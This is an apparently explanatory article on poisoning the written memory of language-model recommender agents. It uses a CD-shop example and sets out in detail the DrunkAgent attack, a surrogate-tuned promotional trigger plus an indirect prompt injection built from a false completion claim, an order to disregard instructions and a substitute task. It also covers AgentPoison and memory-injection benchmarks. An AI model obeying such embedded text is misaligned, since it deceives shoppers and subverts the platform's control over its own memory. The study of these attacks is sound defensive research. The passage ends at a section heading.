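# Corrupting the memory of language-model recommender agents

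## How recommender agents store and use memory

A recommender system is software that picks the few items from a large catalogue that a person sees first. Online shops, streaming services and news sites use them. For most of their history, these systems worked on numbers. Their main method, collaborative filtering, compares records of who bought or rated what. If two customers own many of the same CDs, the system can suggest to one a CD that only the other has bought. Later versions represent each customer and each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use past purchases to adjust those numbers until each customer's embedding is close to those of the items they buy.

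In a recommender agent, a language model ranks items using written memories, such as a paragraph about what a customer likes and dislikes or one about the kind of listener a CD suits. It later rewrites these memories based on what the customer did. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Memory Takes Gradients* that the lasting memory of such agents has almost always been text. This lets outsiders influence the agent, because some of the sentences that reach memory come from places where a seller, another customer or a stranger can write.

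Developers accept the extra complexity because memory tends to improve the rankings. *MemRec* (2026) compares several generations of recommender on four public datasets. Each system ranks ten candidates, one of which the user actually chose. On books, a language model with no memory ranked the chosen book first 31% of the time. iAgent, which keeps one fixed profile per user, scored 39%. Its successor i²Agent, which keeps rewriting the profile, scored 45%, and the MemRec system scored 51%. But AgentCF, which also rewrites its memories, scored 35% on books, below the fixed profile, and 39.1% on films and television, slightly below the 40.5% of the model with no memory.

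### A CD shop with two kinds of agent

AgentCF is still the design to understand first, because later research on attacking recommenders uses it as the target. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023) ran it on Amazon purchase records for CDs and vinyl, so a CD shop is the natural running example.

Every customer in the shop has a user agent, and every CD has an item agent. Each agent uses a language model to represent its customer or CD, and has its own memory. A user agent's memory starts with only a sentence saying that the customer enjoys CDs. An item agent's memory starts with the CD's title and category. The system then replays the customer's real purchases in order and tests whether the user agent would have made each one.

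At each step the user agent faces two CDs, the one the customer bought and a decoy. The design makes the choice hard on purpose. It favours popular discs as decoys and lists the decoy first, because language models lean towards well-known items and towards whatever heads a list. The model reads the customer's memory $M_u$, the decoy's memory $M_{i^-}$ and the bought CD's memory $M_{i^+}$, picks one of the two, and writes an explanation $y$ for the pick $i^o$:

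$$i^{o} = f_{\text{LLM}}(M_u;\ M_{i^-};\ M_{i^+})$$

In one case that Zhang and colleagues print in full, the customer had bought *Brainwashed* and the decoy was a collection of Aerosmith hits. Both albums are classic rock. The user agent had no other basis for choosing, so it picked Aerosmith as the more popular of the two.

A wrong prediction like this sets off reflection, the step in which the model reviews what happened and rewrites its memory. Two prompts follow. One supplies the user agent's old memory, the mistaken pick and the explanation, and asks for a corrected self-description of under 180 words that adds what the purchase revealed and drops whatever it contradicts. The other supplies the customer's self-description together with both CD descriptions, and asks for new wording, at most 50 words per CD, that fits the purchase better. In symbols, with primes for the rewritten texts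 and $M_u^s$ for the customer's current self-description:

$$M_u^{s\prime} \leftarrow \text{Reflection}^{u}(i^o; y; M_u; M_{i^-}; M_{i^+})$$

$$M_{i^+}^{\prime} \leftarrow \text{Reflection}^{i}(i^o; y; M_u; M_{i^-}; M_{i^+})$$

In the *Brainwashed* case, the customer's new memory recorded a taste for experimental and innovative approaches to classic rock. The CD's new memory described the album in nearly the same phrases, as experimental and innovative. The decoy's memory stays unchanged because Zhang and colleagues found that the model otherwise keeps adding complaints to it, even though other customers may well like the disc.

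The system repeats the choice and the reflection until the user agent chooses correctly or two rounds have passed. About 95% of user agents chose correctly after reflecting. If the first choice is correct, the model skips the error analysis but still adds what it has learned to memory, so a purchase leads to a memory update either way. The language model's parameters never change, so all the learning is stored in the memory text.

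User agents have two layers of memory. Short-term memory holds the current self-description, and long-term memory is an archive of earlier ones. At each step, the system adds the current version to the archive before replacing it, so older versions survive a bad rewrite. Item agents have a single memory and no archive, on the reasoning that facts about a CD change little over time. A bad rewrite of a CD's memory therefore replaces the only copy.

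Item memories also carry tastes from one customer to another. The *Brainwashed* description now contains one buyer's preferences, and the next shopper's user agent will read it. Zhang and colleagues tested how far preferences spread this way by giving one user agent an unusual preference that would not have arisen by itself, then letting the agents interact. A growing number of user agents with similar purchase histories came to express the same preference, though the proportion fell as the group grew. Although the experiment had no attacker, it shows that words from one account can reach the memories of others during normal operation. The item prompt accounts for this by warning the model that other users will see the description. It also forbids descriptions that contradict the nature of the CD, but such rules hold only as far as the model follows them.

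It is less clear how much the item memories contribute. On the denser of two CD samples, AgentCF ranked the right CD first out of ten for 20.7% of users, compared with 17.7% when item memories were frozen at title and category. The sample had 100 users, so the difference is about three people. A conventional collaborative-filtering model trained on the full dataset reached 39%, but AgentCF used only about 0.07% of that data. The sample was small because every choice and every memory rewrite requires a paid call to a commercial model. Results on AgentCF, including those of attacks on it, therefore come from small samples.

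### From memories to a ranked list

Once the memories are in place, ranking is a single prompt. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DrunkAgent*, a study of attacks through item descriptions, write that prompt as pieces of text joined end to end. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathcal{R}_u = f_{\text{LLM}}(P \oplus m_u \oplus H_u \oplus C_u)$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining text, $P$ is the fixed template with the instructions, $m_u$ is the user's memory, $H_u$ holds the memories of items the user has already bought, and $C_u$ holds the memories of the candidates. The output $\mathcal{R}_u$ is the ranked list. A design may omit some of these parts, and three versions of the CD shop differ only in which parts they include.

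The basic version, plain AgentCF, uses the input $P \oplus m_u \oplus C_u$. The model receives the customer's short-term memory ($m_u$) and ten CD descriptions ($C_u$), and ranks the CDs by how well they suit the customer.

AgentRAG adds a retrieved passage $m_r$, giving $P \oplus m_u \oplus m_r \oplus C_u$. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of looking up stored text and adding it to a prompt. The system uses the candidates' descriptions as search queries against the customer's long-term memory and retrieves the old self-descriptions that match best. If one candidate is a jazz record, the system can retrieve a remark about jazz from months ago. A CD's description therefore helps determine both whether the CD gets a place in the list and which part of the customer's past the model reads.

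AgentSEQ, the sequential version, includes $H_u$ and has the form $P \oplus m_u \oplus H_u \oplus C_u$. The model reads the customer's earlier purchases in order, each with its item memory, and predicts what should come next. This helps where purchase records are sparse. It also lets the memory of a CD the customer once bought influence a ranking that doesn't include that CD.

The same cycle of reading, acting and writing runs through agents that have nothing to do with shopping. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, describe it with two formulas:

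$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad\qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before session $t$ begins, the retrieval step $\rho$ takes the user's request $x_t$ and fetches relevant text $c_t$ from the memory left by the previous session. After the agent finishes the session, the write step $U$ combines the old memory with the full session record $\tau_t$ to produce the new memory $M_t$. In AgentCF, a session is one purchase, $U$ is reflection, and $\rho$ in the basic version is a lookup by customer and CD.

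The important term is $\tau_t$, which contains the user's request, the agent's reply, and everything that tools returned, such as web pages, emails and documents written by third parties. $U$ receives all of it. Any content kept in memory can enter $c_{t+1}$, where it appears as part of the model's own memory rather than as third-party content.

Agents differ in what triggers a write to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which is also about general agents, lists four triggers. An explicit instruction in the input can tell the agent to remember something. A standing policy in the system prompt can tell it to save whatever seems useful. Some writes come from compaction, in which a long history is summarised when the context window fills up or a session ends. And some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. AgentCF fits none of these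 neatly, because its program triggers an update at every purchase, without the model first deciding that something is worth keeping.

### Kinds of memory, and whose recommendations they touch

Who suffers from a corrupted memory depends on what it holds and who reads it. The CD shop could contain four kinds.

| Kind of memory | What it would hold in the CD shop | What can change it | Whose rankings draw on it |
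|---|---|---|---|
| Profile memory | What one customer likes and dislikes | That customer's purchases and requests, and content the agent reads on their behalf | That customer's |
| Item memory | A CD's features and the listeners it suits | The seller's description and the purchases of every buyer | Those of everyone for whom the CD is a candidate |
| Reflection memory | Conclusions from past errors, such as "popularity is a poor guide here" | The model, from feedback on its own choices | One customer's or everyone's, depending on the design |
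| Experience memory | Records of past requests, how the agent handled them and what came of it | Any user whose tasks enter the store | Those of anyone who makes a similar request |

The boundaries between these types of memory are loose. AgentCF writes the results of reflections into profile and item memories instead of keeping a separate store for reflections. Dash and colleagues divide the memory of general agents differently. Their factual memory would cover both profiles and item descriptions, while experience memory remains its own class. They also add procedural memory, which holds step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows.

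The harm from corrupted memory depends more on whether the memory is private or shared than on any of these labels. Memory is shared when one user's interactions can change it and another user's recommendations draw on it. An attacker who wants to plant a false statement in a private profile must reach that user's agent, and the statement misleads only that user, whereas a false statement in shared memory can also mislead users the attacker knows nothing about.

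AgentCF keeps a separate profile for each customer, but its item memories are shared in the sense that matters to an attacker, because one customer's purchase rewrites text that other customers' agents read. *AMEM4Rec* (Nguyen, Kieu and Le, 2026) and *MemRec* both describe AgentCF's memories as isolated, which is right only for the profiles.

Newer designs deliberately share far more between customers. AMEM4Rec slides a window along each customer's purchase history and has a language model describe the pattern in it, such as a shift from hits collections towards live albums. The descriptions go into one global pool. For each new description, the system finds the most similar existing entries by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and uses a set of thresholds to decide whether to store the new description, revise the old entries, or both. A language model then judges whether the patterns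 belong together, and any revised entry replaces the old one. To rank items for any customer, the system retrieves matching patterns from the pool. Neither the thresholds nor the language model checks whether the purchases behind a pattern came from a genuine customer.

The MemRec system connects users and items in a graph. After a purchase, a smaller language model updates the customer's memory and the item's memory, and passes a shared theme on to the memories of neighbouring users and items, all in one call. Without this spreading, the share of users whose chosen book was ranked first fell from 52.7% to 50.5%. With 30% noise in users' histories, in the form of random fake items, the share was still 49.1%. Random noise doesn't consistently favour any one item, however, so this result is little evidence of how the system would handle text written to promote one.

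CoVeMem, a recent design from Chen and colleagues, stores part of its memory as numerical vectors rather than text. It learns vectors for users and items from purchase records and trains the language model to read them. Rewriting a CD's description would not change these vectors. However, CoVeMem still keeps a short written profile of each user and shows the model the candidates' titles, so text still has some influence on its recommendations. It matched or beat the strongest text-memory system on 19 of 20 measurements.

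### The attacker's goals and ways in

The attacker is usually a seller who wants one CD, the target item, to appear near the top of as many customers' lists as possible. The seller's second goal is to stay unnoticed, because a platform that spots the manipulation will remove it. Other attackers might want to plant a false preference in one person's profile, or to make recommendations worse for everyone.

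Most of the research assumes a black-box attack, in which the attacker does not know the victim system's model, prompts or stored memories. According to Dash and colleagues, the attacker must cause a memory write, control its content, and get the poisoned entry retrieved later. Item memory in a recommender makes the first and third easier, because the shop writes a memory for every CD it lists and the model reads that memory whenever the CD is a candidate. The attacker still has to control the text and keep control of it through later rewrites.

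An attacker can influence the memory store without direct access to it. The seller of a CD, for example, writes its description, which AgentCF-style systems use as the item agent's initial memory. Sellers can also revise their descriptions at any time. Yang and colleagues' DrunkAgent attack exploits this control over descriptions.

An attacker can also corrupt memory through an ordinary account. The account's queries and purchases feed the write step, and where memory is shared, the results reach other users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) demonstrates this on other kinds of agent, using only queries. In the CD shop, the equivalent would be an attacker buying a disc so that reflection rewrites the disc's description.

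Finally, an attacker can use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in published text that an agent will later read as data. Yang and colleagues model this in MemoryDojo by appending a poisoned passage once to a single tool result, after which the attacker does nothing more. The attack can reach private profiles because the victim's own agent brings the text into them. AgentCF is not vulnerable because it reads no outside pages, but a shopping assistant that browses reviews would be. The evidence for this attack comes mainly from general agents rather than recommenders.

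Early work assumed instead that the attacker could edit the memory store directly. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, none of them recommenders. They assumed that the attacker could insert records into the memory database and had full access to the embedder, the model that turns text into vectors for retrieval. Each planted record paired an ordinary query containing a special phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop. They optimised the phrase so that the embedder would place any query containing it close to the planted records and far from normal queries, causing the agent to retrieve those records. The agents handled queries without the phrase almost as well as before.

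Chen and colleagues planted only 20 records among some 23,000 driving experiences, and 4 among 10,000 encyclopedia passages. They put the poisoned share below 0.1%, although two records among about 700 in the health agent's memory is closer to 0.3%. In practice, their attack works only when the user's query contains the phrase, which they call a trigger. In attacks on recommenders, "trigger" instead means crafted text that, once in memory, makes the model favour the target item whatever the customer types.

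Attacks that corrupt recommenders are much older than language models. In a shilling attack, someone registers fake accounts and uses them to rate items, which distorts the training data of a collaborative-filtering model. The damage appears after the next round of training, as shifted embeddings. Yang and colleagues argue in the DrunkAgent study that such attacks transfer badly to recommenders built on language models, because these seldom need retraining and numerical ratings carry no meaning for a system that reads text. The argument is sound for ratings but weaker for fake purchases, which AgentCF would turn into sentences. A design like CoVeMem also depends on the kind of data that shilling corrupts, because its vectors come from interaction records.

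### How studies measure success

Hit ratio at $k$, or HR@k, is the share of users whose top $k$ recommendations include the target item. Suppose ten customers each receive a ranking of ten CDs, and the target CD lands in positions 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It is in the top three for four customers and first for one, so HR@3 is 0.4 and HR@1 is 0.1. Shuffling the CDs at random would give an average HR@3 of 0.3 and HR@1 of 0.1, so this hypothetical attack does barely better than chance.

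NDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also rewards a higher position. With a single target item at rank $r$, each user contributes

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} & \text{if } r \le k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the study reports the average. First place earns 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5. In the example, NDCG@3 is (1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10, or about 0.26. Had the target come first for all four of those customers, HR@3 would still be 0.4 but NDCG@3 would rise to 0.4. At $k = 1$ the two measures coincide.

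Both measures describe how accurate a recommender is when applied to the item a user really bought, as in the comparison of memory designs above, and how well an attack works when applied to the attacker's target item. The DrunkAgent experiments use ten-item lists that always contain the target, so their hit ratios don't account for the difficulty of getting an item onto the list. In a real shop, a system that needs less computation may first narrow thousands of CDs down to a few candidates.

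Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs, but studies use different outcomes. AgentPoison reports three versions. Retrieval succeeds when every record the agent fetches is poisoned, which happened in about 81% of trials on average. Action success is the share of those trials in which the agent then chose the harmful action (59%). End-to-end success requires the final effect in the environment, for example a collision (63%). The abstract's figure of over 80% matches the retrieval measure and is well above the rate of actual harm.

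Other studies of general agents define success differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the memory store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Yang and colleagues measure each stage separately in MemoryDojo. Their insertion rate is the share of runs in which some of the poison ends up in memory. Their retrieval rate is the share of later sessions that fetch at least one poisoned entry, a much easier test than AgentPoison's. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim at least once after the session in which the poison arrived, which excludes an agent that obeys a malicious page immediately but remembers nothing. Because these measures differ, percentages from the studies cannot be ranked against each other.

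Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and researchers use it as a rough gauge of whether a crafted description looks natural. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(w_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose scores low, while typing errors and random strings score high, so a shop could flag descriptions above some threshold. Because perplexity measures only fluency, this check is no more likely to flag a false description of a CD than an equally well-written true one.

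## Item descriptions written to enter memory and stay there

DrunkAgent is an attack in which a seller writes an item's public description so that it enters the item agent's memory and stays there after customers buy the item. Yang and colleagues released their study of it in March 2025 and revised it that October. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the algorithm in detail. The attack first searches for an effective trigger, then adds instructions that stop the item agent from rewriting it.

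In the CD shop, a description is of little use to the seller unless it persuades the model and stays in the item agent's memory. The first purchase can lead the agent to replace it.

### What the seller knows and controls

Yang and colleagues designed DrunkAgent as a black-box attack. The seller sees only what any visitor can see, such as titles, descriptions and reviews, all of which a simple crawler can collect.

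The seller can change only the target item's own listing, as sellers ordinarily can. Amazon lets sellers upload item descriptions, and YouTube lets creators write titles and descriptions for their videos. Yang and colleagues contrast this with CheatAgent, an earlier attack on language-model recommenders that alters the recommender's prompt template and its users' purchase histories. A seller cannot edit a shop's prompts, and because the prompt lists purchases by date, a seller cannot easily insert one into the middle of someone else's history.

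The attack edits an item's description and leaves its title unchanged. Some earlier attacks on language-model recommenders added a few positive words to titles, but titles are short and shoppers see them constantly, so even a small change stands out. A change is easier to hide in a longer description, and every later version of the item's memory starts from that description.

Testing hundreds of drafts on the live shop could make the platform suspicious. The seller therefore tests them on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the shop's recommender, and uploads only the finished text.

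The attacker in the experiments has a little knowledge of the victim systems, because the surrogate's prompt borrows from material that AgentCF's designers published. The prompt gives the model the role of a CD enthusiast and uses AgentCF's default sentence about enjoying CDs as the customer's memory. The victim systems' prompts are longer, ask for step-by-step reasoning and contain memories learned from real purchases. Like the surrogate's prompt, they list ten CDs with the target last and ask for the answer in the same numbered format. A real seller could find AgentCF's prompts as easily as a researcher can, but a shop with an unpublished design would probably be harder to attack.

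### Practising on a surrogate

Yang and colleagues chose Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, as the surrogate. The recommenders they attacked in the main experiments ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, now several generations old, that outsiders can use only by sending it prompts. With a downloaded model, the attacker can read the exact probability of every word it might produce. These probabilities are useful early on, when the target may rank last with every draft of its description, because they still show which draft came closest to winning.

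The attacker gives the surrogate the shop's job under deliberately unfavourable conditions. In slightly simplified notation, the prompt is

$$X \oplus d = P \oplus m_g \oplus C_p \oplus d$$

where $X$ is everything except the target item, $P$ is the template with the instructions, $m_g$ is the memory of a generic customer, $C_p$ holds the descriptions of popular rivals, and $d$ is the draft description of the target.

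The attacker cannot see real customers' memories, so it substitutes a generic customer's memory, which records only that the customer enjoys CDs. The lack of detail also helps the attack, because a draft tuned to a progressive metal fan might win over only similar listeners. A draft can succeed with the generic customer only through broader appeal.

The rivals are the CDs with the most buyers. Yang and colleagues reason that a description able to lift the target above these bestsellers should also lift it above ordinary CDs. Older shilling attacks also used popular items, adding them to the histories of fake accounts so that the target would share in their popularity.

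Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the rivals, which were popular CDs, by picking out each CD's useful features and adding details from its own knowledge. The full product descriptions on Amazon are often long and repetitive, and several together could exceed the amount of text the surrogate can read. The default item memory, a line with the title and category, contains so little that almost any draft would beat it, and the search would stop improving too soon. With GPT-4's descriptions, the target competes with well-described CDs, much as it would in a shop where the rivals' memories already reflect their buyers' tastes.

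The target comes last in the list, so a description that gets it chosen must also overcome the model's bias towards items at the top.

### Searching for the wording

To score a draft, the attacker writes out the answer they want and measures how likely the surrogate is to produce it. The album in the paper's examples is *Counterparts*, filed under progressive metal. The wanted answer is the heading of the ranked list followed by *Counterparts* in first place. If that answer consists of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_L$, the loss for draft $d$ is

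$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\log P(r_1, \dots, r_L \mid X \oplus d) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(r_l \mid X \oplus d \oplus r_{<l})$$

Here $r_{<l}$ is the answer's tokens before $r_l$. A lower loss is better for the attacker. The loss is about 0.7 when the surrogate gives the answer the attacker wants a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

Only first place counts in this formula. A draft that reliably brings the target to second place scores no better than one that leaves it tenth, unless it also raises the chance of coming first. The finished attack likewise tended to put the target either first or outside the top three. Against AgentCF, it put the target CD first for 40 of 99 customers and second or third for only 3 more.

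The search itself runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes ten drafts. Its instructions include the aim of promoting the item, and they ask for variety and for wording general enough to work for other items.
2. The surrogate scores all ten, and the five best go through to the next round unchanged.
3. The program draws five texts at random from the ten, with better chances for those that have a lower loss.
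4. It cuts the drawn texts at random points and swaps pieces between pairs of them.
5. GPT-4 repairs the results and may add new wording, within a length limit. The five repaired texts join the five kept earlier, which makes ten again.

This continues for 20 rounds, or until the drafts reach first place consistently. The draft with the lowest loss becomes the trigger.

The random draw in step 3 uses the softmax function, which turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to one:

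$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}(d_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\mathcal{L}(d_j)}}$$

If there were only three drafts, with invented losses of 0.5, 1.2 and 2.3, raising $e$ to the negative of each loss would give 0.61, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each by their total, about 1.01, gives selection chances of roughly 60%, 30% and 10%. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a draft makes the surrogate put the target first, $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ is that probability. A draft with twice another's probability is therefore twice as likely to be drawn.

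The sum covers all ten drafts, so a strong draft can survive unchanged and also supply pieces for new ones. Weak drafts keep a small chance of contributing, which helps prevent the search from filling up with near copies of one strong early draft. Yang and colleagues call the procedure a greedy search. Keeping the five best drafts is greedy, but drawing and splicing drafts resembles a genetic algorithm, which builds new solutions from parts of old ones. Yang's team took the idea from research on jailbreaks, in which attackers search for prompts that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

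Splicing can join half of one sentence to half of another, so GPT-4 repairs the text in every round. If one draft opens with the musicianship on *Counterparts* and another closes with its production, GPT-4 can turn the two halves into a coherent paragraph. It also adds new words, without which the search could only rearrange those in the original ten drafts. The length limit keeps the new wording from crowding out phrases that have already proved useful.

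The whole process requires few resources. Yang and colleagues report that DrunkAgent uses 20 queries, compared with between 23 and 100 for six older attacks, but their 20 is the number of rounds. Each round produces five new drafts, so a full search scores roughly a hundred texts and requests about as many rewrites from GPT-4. None of these queries goes to the shop. A complete experimental run, including the evaluation, took less than two hours and used under 30 gigabytes of graphics memory.

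The resulting text reads like sales copy, combining general praise of the item's features with strong claims that it deserves to be considered before anything else. Yang and colleagues think this combination is why a text tuned on Llama 3 also works on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggest that models with a similar command of language respond to similar phrases, but they report no experiment that isolates the phrases responsible.

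### Why reflection wears the text away

The seller uploads the description. Then somebody buys *Counterparts*, and the item agent reflects on the purchase.

Zhang and colleagues print the prompt for this step of AgentCF, and its details explain why a seller's text seldom lasts. They instruct the model to find the features in the old description that led the user agent to choose the wrong CD, and to change them. The model must then give features that match the buyer's tastes and draw a sharper contrast between the CD the buyer liked and the one they rejected. Finally, it must merge all this with the old description, keeping what is valuable. The new text may not exceed 50 words and should contain only features that set the CD apart from others.

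General praise fits these instructions badly. A claim that everyone should own *Counterparts* includes nothing specific about it, so the instructions give the model good reason to drop the claim. The word limit is another reason, because each buyer's preferences need space and a vague sentence is the easiest thing to cut.

In an example from the AgentCF paper, the memory for the album *Highway to Hell* first describes it as suited to fans of classic rock. After one purchase, the memory describes it as suited to people who want energetic, guitar-driven music. The more specific description helps an honest shop by identifying a particular kind of listener, but it works against a seller who wants to reach every customer.

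Reflection does not automatically remove flattery. Zhang and colleagues print several item memories that describe CDs as essential purchases, with no attacker involved. But a seller's enthusiastic description no longer stands out once rivals' memories also contain praise matched to particular tastes.

Rewriting can also lose the exact wording that the search selected for its effect on the surrogate, but this is probably the smaller problem. The attack still worked when Yang and colleagues tried paraphrasing as a defence, so a change of phrasing alone does not stop it. Reflection also changes the content, replacing a broad appeal with the preferences of individual buyers.

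Older text attacks are even less suited to surviving this process. Yang and colleagues applied six of them to item descriptions. Two misspell words or insert punctuation into them, two replace words with synonyms or with alternatives that fit the context, and the other two append a couple of positive words or have GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the description as short praise. A model writing a new 50-word text is unlikely to copy a misspelling or a stray hyphen, and two positive words at the end add no information about the item. On musical instruments, AgentCF ranked the target first less often under each of the six attacks than with an ordinary description. Yang and colleagues suggest that badly formed descriptions disrupt the item's memory as it updates.

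A text seems to wear away after only a few purchases. Customers in these experiments bought the average item only about once, with 800 purchases of 777 different CDs, 693 of 619 office products and 588 of 483 instruments. The hit ratios suggest that the targets were also bought about once each. They all correspond to whole numbers of customers out of 99, 98 and 97, while the three samples contain 100, 99 and 98 customers, as one would expect if a single customer in each sample had already bought the target and was not counted. If so, any dilution came from one purchase and at most two rounds of rewriting, while a popular CD in a real shop would go through far more of both.

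### Instructions that block the update

To keep the trigger in place, the seller adds a second passage to the description, an indirect prompt injection addressed to the language model that will later rewrite the item's memory. The passage takes effect only when the shop's program copies the description into a reflection prompt and asks the model for a new version of the memory.

Yang and colleagues combine five kinds of text, which they adapted from research on prompt injection against plain language models:

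- a false report that the model has already finished the task it was given
- a direction to disregard the instructions that surround the passage
- dividers that make the passage look like a separate, new task
- the new task itself, which is to return the trigger and add nothing to it
- line breaks and emphatic punctuation, which suggest a change of context and a sense of urgency

The new task is the instruction the attacker wants carried out, and the other elements make the model more likely to follow it. All of them exploit the fact that the model receives the shop's instructions and the seller's description as one continuous text. It has only the wording to distinguish instructions it should follow from information about a CD.

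The order of the elements affects how well they work, so the attacker tests arrangements on the surrogate, using a prompt that imitates a memory update. In simplified form, the aim is to find the arrangement $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}\big(f(X_s \oplus q \oplus d^{*}) = a\big)\right]$$

Here $d^{*}$ is the finished trigger, $X_s$ is the imitation update prompt, $f$ is the surrogate, and $a$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, in which the item agent learns nothing from the purchase. $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when this happens and zero otherwise, so the expression measures how often the blocking succeeds. The search continues until the simulated item agent stops updating. The seller then uploads the trigger with the winning arrangement of instructions.

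Until the first customer buys *Counterparts*, the item's memory is a copy of its public description, including both the trigger and the instructions. On that first purchase, the program puts this memory into the reflection prompt alongside the customer's self-description and the memory of the decoy CD. The model returns only the trigger instead of adapting the text to the customer, and the program saves the trigger as the new memory. The update looks normal to the shop because the program requested a CD description and received one, but that description contains nothing about the customer's taste.

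The instructions have now caused their own removal from the memory store. An engineer who inspects the store afterwards will find a fluent, rather enthusiastic description of *Counterparts*, but the product page still shows that description followed by text plainly written for a machine. A platform would therefore be more likely to catch this attack by checking what sellers upload than by auditing its stored memories. The trigger's natural style only partly disguises the attack, because the seller has to publish the instructions too.

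A CD's memory starts with the full description, including its instructions, and keeps it until the CD is first sold. Until then, every ranking prompt that lists the CD also contains those instructions.

The instructions could also affect the customer's self-description, which the seller never targeted. The separate prompt that rewrites it also includes the memories of both CDs. A model that followed the injected task there would replace the self-description with an advertisement for *Counterparts*. The design makes this possible, but the experiments on DrunkAgent measured the promotion of target items instead. The error would be reversible, since AgentCF archives old self-descriptions.

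### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on each part by removing one at a time (an ablation), with plain AgentCF as the victim. One version skipped the search but kept the blocking instructions. The other used the fully optimised trigger without the instructions, so reflection could rewrite it freely. The table gives HR@1, with the corresponding number of customers in brackets.

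| Dataset | Full attack | Without the search | Without the blocking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 0.404 (40 of 99) | 0.081 (8) | 0.071 (7) |
| Office products | 0.245 (24 of 98) | 0.133 (13) | 0.061 (6) |
| Musical instruments | 0.227 (22 of 97) | 0.155 (15) | 0.031 (3) |

Without the blocking text, the attack has almost no effect. The target came first for 7, 6 and 3 customers on the three datasets, compared with 5, 3 and 4 when it had an ordinary description. The same trigger had won over 40 customers on the CD data, but once reflection could rewrite it, it won only two more than the ordinary description. This is the best evidence that AgentCF's normal memory updates offer some protection against promotional text, even though nobody designed them to do so.

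The search matters more for some product categories than for others. Without it, the attack relies on GPT-4's initial persuasive text and on the blocking instructions that keep that text in memory. On musical instruments, this was enough for 15 of the 22 customers. Yang and colleagues call the loss from removing the search moderate, and they credit the quality of GPT-4's first drafts. That description fits the results for instruments and perhaps for office products, where the attack lost a little under half of its effect.

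The CD figures don't clearly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the blocking instructions contribute more than the search. Removing the search cut the number of customers from 40 to 8, a loss of 80%, which is almost as large as the loss from removing the blocking text. By a looser measure, the search mattered more, since the target reached the top three for 19 customers without the search and 22 without the blocking text. Without the search, GPT-4's early drafts stayed in memory but achieved little. The optimised trigger also achieved little without the blocking text, because it did not stay in memory.

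The reason the datasets differ is hard to establish. Each dataset appears to have had a single target item in this experiment, since the table gives whole numbers. The album may have been harder to promote with ordinary praise than the guitar accessory, and a different album might have given a different result. The large gaps, such as 40 customers against 8, are too wide to be due to chance in which customers were sampled, but they could still depend on the item. Yang and colleagues report similar tendencies for AgentRAG, which retrieves old self-descriptions, and AgentSEQ, which reads past purchases, so the pattern at least does not depend on one way of building the ranking prompt.

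The comparison with an ordinary description is also uneven. Following AgentCF, the ordinary description in these tests was a single line with the title and category, while the attacked item had a paragraph of persuasive prose. A longer description might help an item even without optimisation. The version without the search is a rough check on this, because it combines persuasive prose with protection from rewriting. It gained only three customers over the ordinary description on CDs, but eleven on instruments. Much of the attack's success on instruments may therefore come from a rich description that never changes, which a seller could write without a surrogate or a search.

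Yang and colleagues also tested whether more reflection would overcome the blocking instructions. They raised AgentCF's limit from the normal 2 rounds per purchase to 5, 10 and 20. The instructions prevented the update in 100% of cases at all four settings, on all three datasets.

This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently obeyed the injected task, but weaker evidence that the trigger can last through many rewrites. The figures 5, 10 and 20 are upper limits on the number of rounds, because AgentCF stops as soon as the user agent chooses correctly. In AgentCF's original tests, nearly all user agents did so within the normal limit. A persuasive trigger in the item's memory may make the user agent pick the CD even sooner, so a limit of 20 rounds may have led to hardly more rewriting than a limit of 2.

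The test also repeats the update for a single purchase, while a successful CD has many buyers. If the first update leaves only the trigger in memory, the instructions protecting it are gone when the second customer buys the disc. Unless the shop goes back to the public description, the item agent would then read an unprotected text and could rewrite it as usual, as in the ablation without the blocking text. The seller could edit the listing again after each sale, but this would help only if the shop rebuilds an item's memory whenever its description changes.

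## How far a poisoned description moves an item up the list

Yang and colleagues tested their finished descriptions on three samples of Amazon data, covering CDs, office products and musical instruments. They attached the description to a target item and let the agents replay the purchases and rewrite their memories. Then they had the shop rank the target and nine others for each customer, with the nine drawn at random from items the customer had never bought.

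Each sample contained about 100 customers, but the hit ratios exclude one, probably someone who had already bought the target. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study on detecting such attacks, defines the hit ratio over customers who have not already bought the target.

The victim systems, AgentCF, AgentRAG and AgentSEQ, all ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their prompts told the model to work out the customer's likes and dislikes and then judge the ten candidates against them. Yang and colleagues set the model to always choose the most probable next word. They report a single figure for each test, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

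### First place before and after the attack

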